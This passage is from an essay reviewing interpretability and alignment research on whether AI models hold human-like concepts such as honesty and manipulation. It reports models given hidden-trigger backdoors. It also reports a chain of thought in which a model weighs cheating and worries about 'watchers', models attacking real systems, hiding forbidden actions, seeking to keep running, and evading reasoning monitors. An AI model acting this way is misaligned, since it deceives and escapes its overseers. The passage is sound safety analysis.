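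A claim to have found human concepts in a model is more convincing when researchers also show that a random network, or a random direction in the same network, fails the same test. The claim is also more convincing if changing the supposed concept changes the model's behaviour, although Méloux and colleagues warn that even such tests can mislead.

Naming a neuron also explains little about how thousands of them work together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because researchers can name individual neurons without understanding what they do together.

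The number of neurons involved also grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in one part of their model, leaving 320 of 4,096 for each token in each layer, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token, so a full account of any of its decisions would be much longer.

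In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people may need to invent words for any machine concepts that have no human names. They taught a language model new words for properties of its responses, including length and variety, then controlled those properties by using the words in requests. People already have words for length and variety, so these trials don't show that a new word could teach people a concept they lack. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions came closer to learning such a concept, but they learned from examples rather than words.

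Two leading laboratories have meanwhile given up on complete explanations as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

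### What later training changes

Post-training could change a model's categories or only which of them it acts on. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons in several models before and after further training. Other researchers had made some of these models misbehave only when a hidden trigger appeared, and had made others broadly harmful through narrow training on bad examples. In these cases, the new behaviour reused functions that neurons already had from text prediction.

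Shone and Dunlap tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity from a model, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead. They also steered a model's behaviour by adding a chosen neuron's fixed list of numbers to the model's internal numbers, which worked about as well as methods that need special training. This steering result is some of the better evidence that models use the parts researchers have named, because changing a named part changed the behaviour.

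If this pattern is general, inherited categories will usually survive post-training, which will instead change when the model applies them. But giving an open model one specific fault is probably a much smaller intervention than the long reward-based training behind current commercial models. The closest to a direct measurement of that training is Studdiford's survey of open models, in which training on automatically scored tasks changed agreement with human judgments less than other post-training did. However, the survey covered objects and emotions, not concepts such as honesty.

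Changes in how models use words are easier to see. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, working through a problem in text before answering. Carlsmith says that transcripts published by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, give a creepy impression of a "strange, alien mind". In one, a model considering whether to cheat keeps repeating the phrase "they parted illusions". It also writes that there "may be meta-level watchers". The vocabulary has drifted far from English, but a human cheat would also worry about being watched. Carlsmith regards the interpretation of such transcripts as an open question.

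The latest models make this kind of evidence scarcer. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning may still use human concepts, but this is harder to check.

In late 2025, Carlsmith reviewed cases of models misbehaving and knew of none in which a model had gone badly wrong while pursuing a goal that seemed especially strange. The models had mostly been trying to be helpful, finish a task or keep themselves running. Lindsey says that Claude and other models have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People can easily describe such conduct, but finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted often takes an investigation.

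If a model's concepts changed while its words stayed the same, that would be more worrying than odd phrases, because nobody would notice it by reading. Researchers could look for such changes by testing a single model at every stage of reward-based training. They could check which borderline statements activate its representation of honesty, and whether changing that representation still changes what the model reports about its own work.

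### Close to honesty, and close to manipulation

The question for safety is how much drift people could tolerate. Carlsmith's "schmonesty", the concept that agrees with honesty in every case in training, would worry anyone who thinks an AI's values must be exactly right. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's argument that engineers couldn't build a paperclip maximiser even if they tried, because its search would lead it to borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and people don't. If the engineers told it to ask them first, it would find borderline cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes".

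Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure an AI actually puts on it. An AI that uses honesty to rule out certain statements puts less pressure on the concept than one that tries to make the world as honest as possible. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose schmonesty wrongly approves one dishonest message in a thousand. An AI that drafts a single message and checks it will make that mistake 0.1% of the time. If it searches through *n* different messages for the most persuasive one that passes the check, the chance that at least one bad message gets through, assuming the errors are independent, is:

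1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 63% for a thousand messages and over 99% for five thousand. If the deceptive messages are also the more persuasive ones, the AI will tend to choose them, even though it never sends anything it classes as dishonest. Carlsmith acknowledges a version of this problem, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which an AI that wants an outcome badly enough will find the closest route its rules don't forbid.

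Carlsmith still thinks a near match may do for most purposes. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can misclassify a doctored picture that would fool no human and yet be reliable enough for everyday use. The behaviour people most need to prevent, such as killing everyone or escaping from the company's computers, isn't near the boundary of any concept. Borderline cases also often matter less. Someone who values life, for example, may not mind much how an AI classifies a self-copying pattern in a computer program. And when an AI is unsure, it can often ask.

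Manipulation is the exception that concerns Carlsmith most. People only roughly know where persuasion turns into manipulation, and a very capable AI would face the question constantly, because it could predict people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser can. For example, an AI telling a patient about an operation can say that 90 in 100 patients survive or that 10 in 100 die. Both are true, but if the AI knows that this patient will consent after the first and refuse after the second, it effectively makes the decision by choosing its words. Asking the patient which wording they prefer may not help, since the answer could depend on how the AI words that question. In other cases there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for any human to follow.

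Extending "manipulation" to such cases requires something like philosophy, and Carlsmith suspects there may be no objectively correct way to do it. People would want an AI to extend the concept as they would on reflection. He expects advanced AIs to be capable of this eventually, so the harder task is to make them disposed to do it. For other difficult questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, he suggests waiting until safe but imperfect AIs can help. People can't put off the question of manipulation in the same way, because those AIs might already be able to manipulate them.

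One critic, in a comment on the essay, doubts that developers have the means to teach this. Human judgments of philosophical work are slow and expensive to collect, and they may be an unsafe training signal for a system that argues more convincingly than people do. Carlsmith concedes part of this, because ethics never produces results that show a view was wrong, as events can for a forecast. The critic adds that much human philosophy must be mistaken, because philosophers disagree so much. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce them all, and neither seems acceptable.

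The same critic fears that AIs will overtake people in most fields while their own philosophy remains distorted, and that it will then be too late to stop. The critic sees no way out unless the AIs themselves notice that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that is dangerous. Another reader objects to the whole scenario, arguing that a world where people must rely on an AI's own idea of manipulation is already absurdly dangerous. Carlsmith's view is fairly close to this. He thinks relying on AIs with strange motives might work, but he finds it alarming that anyone would need to try.
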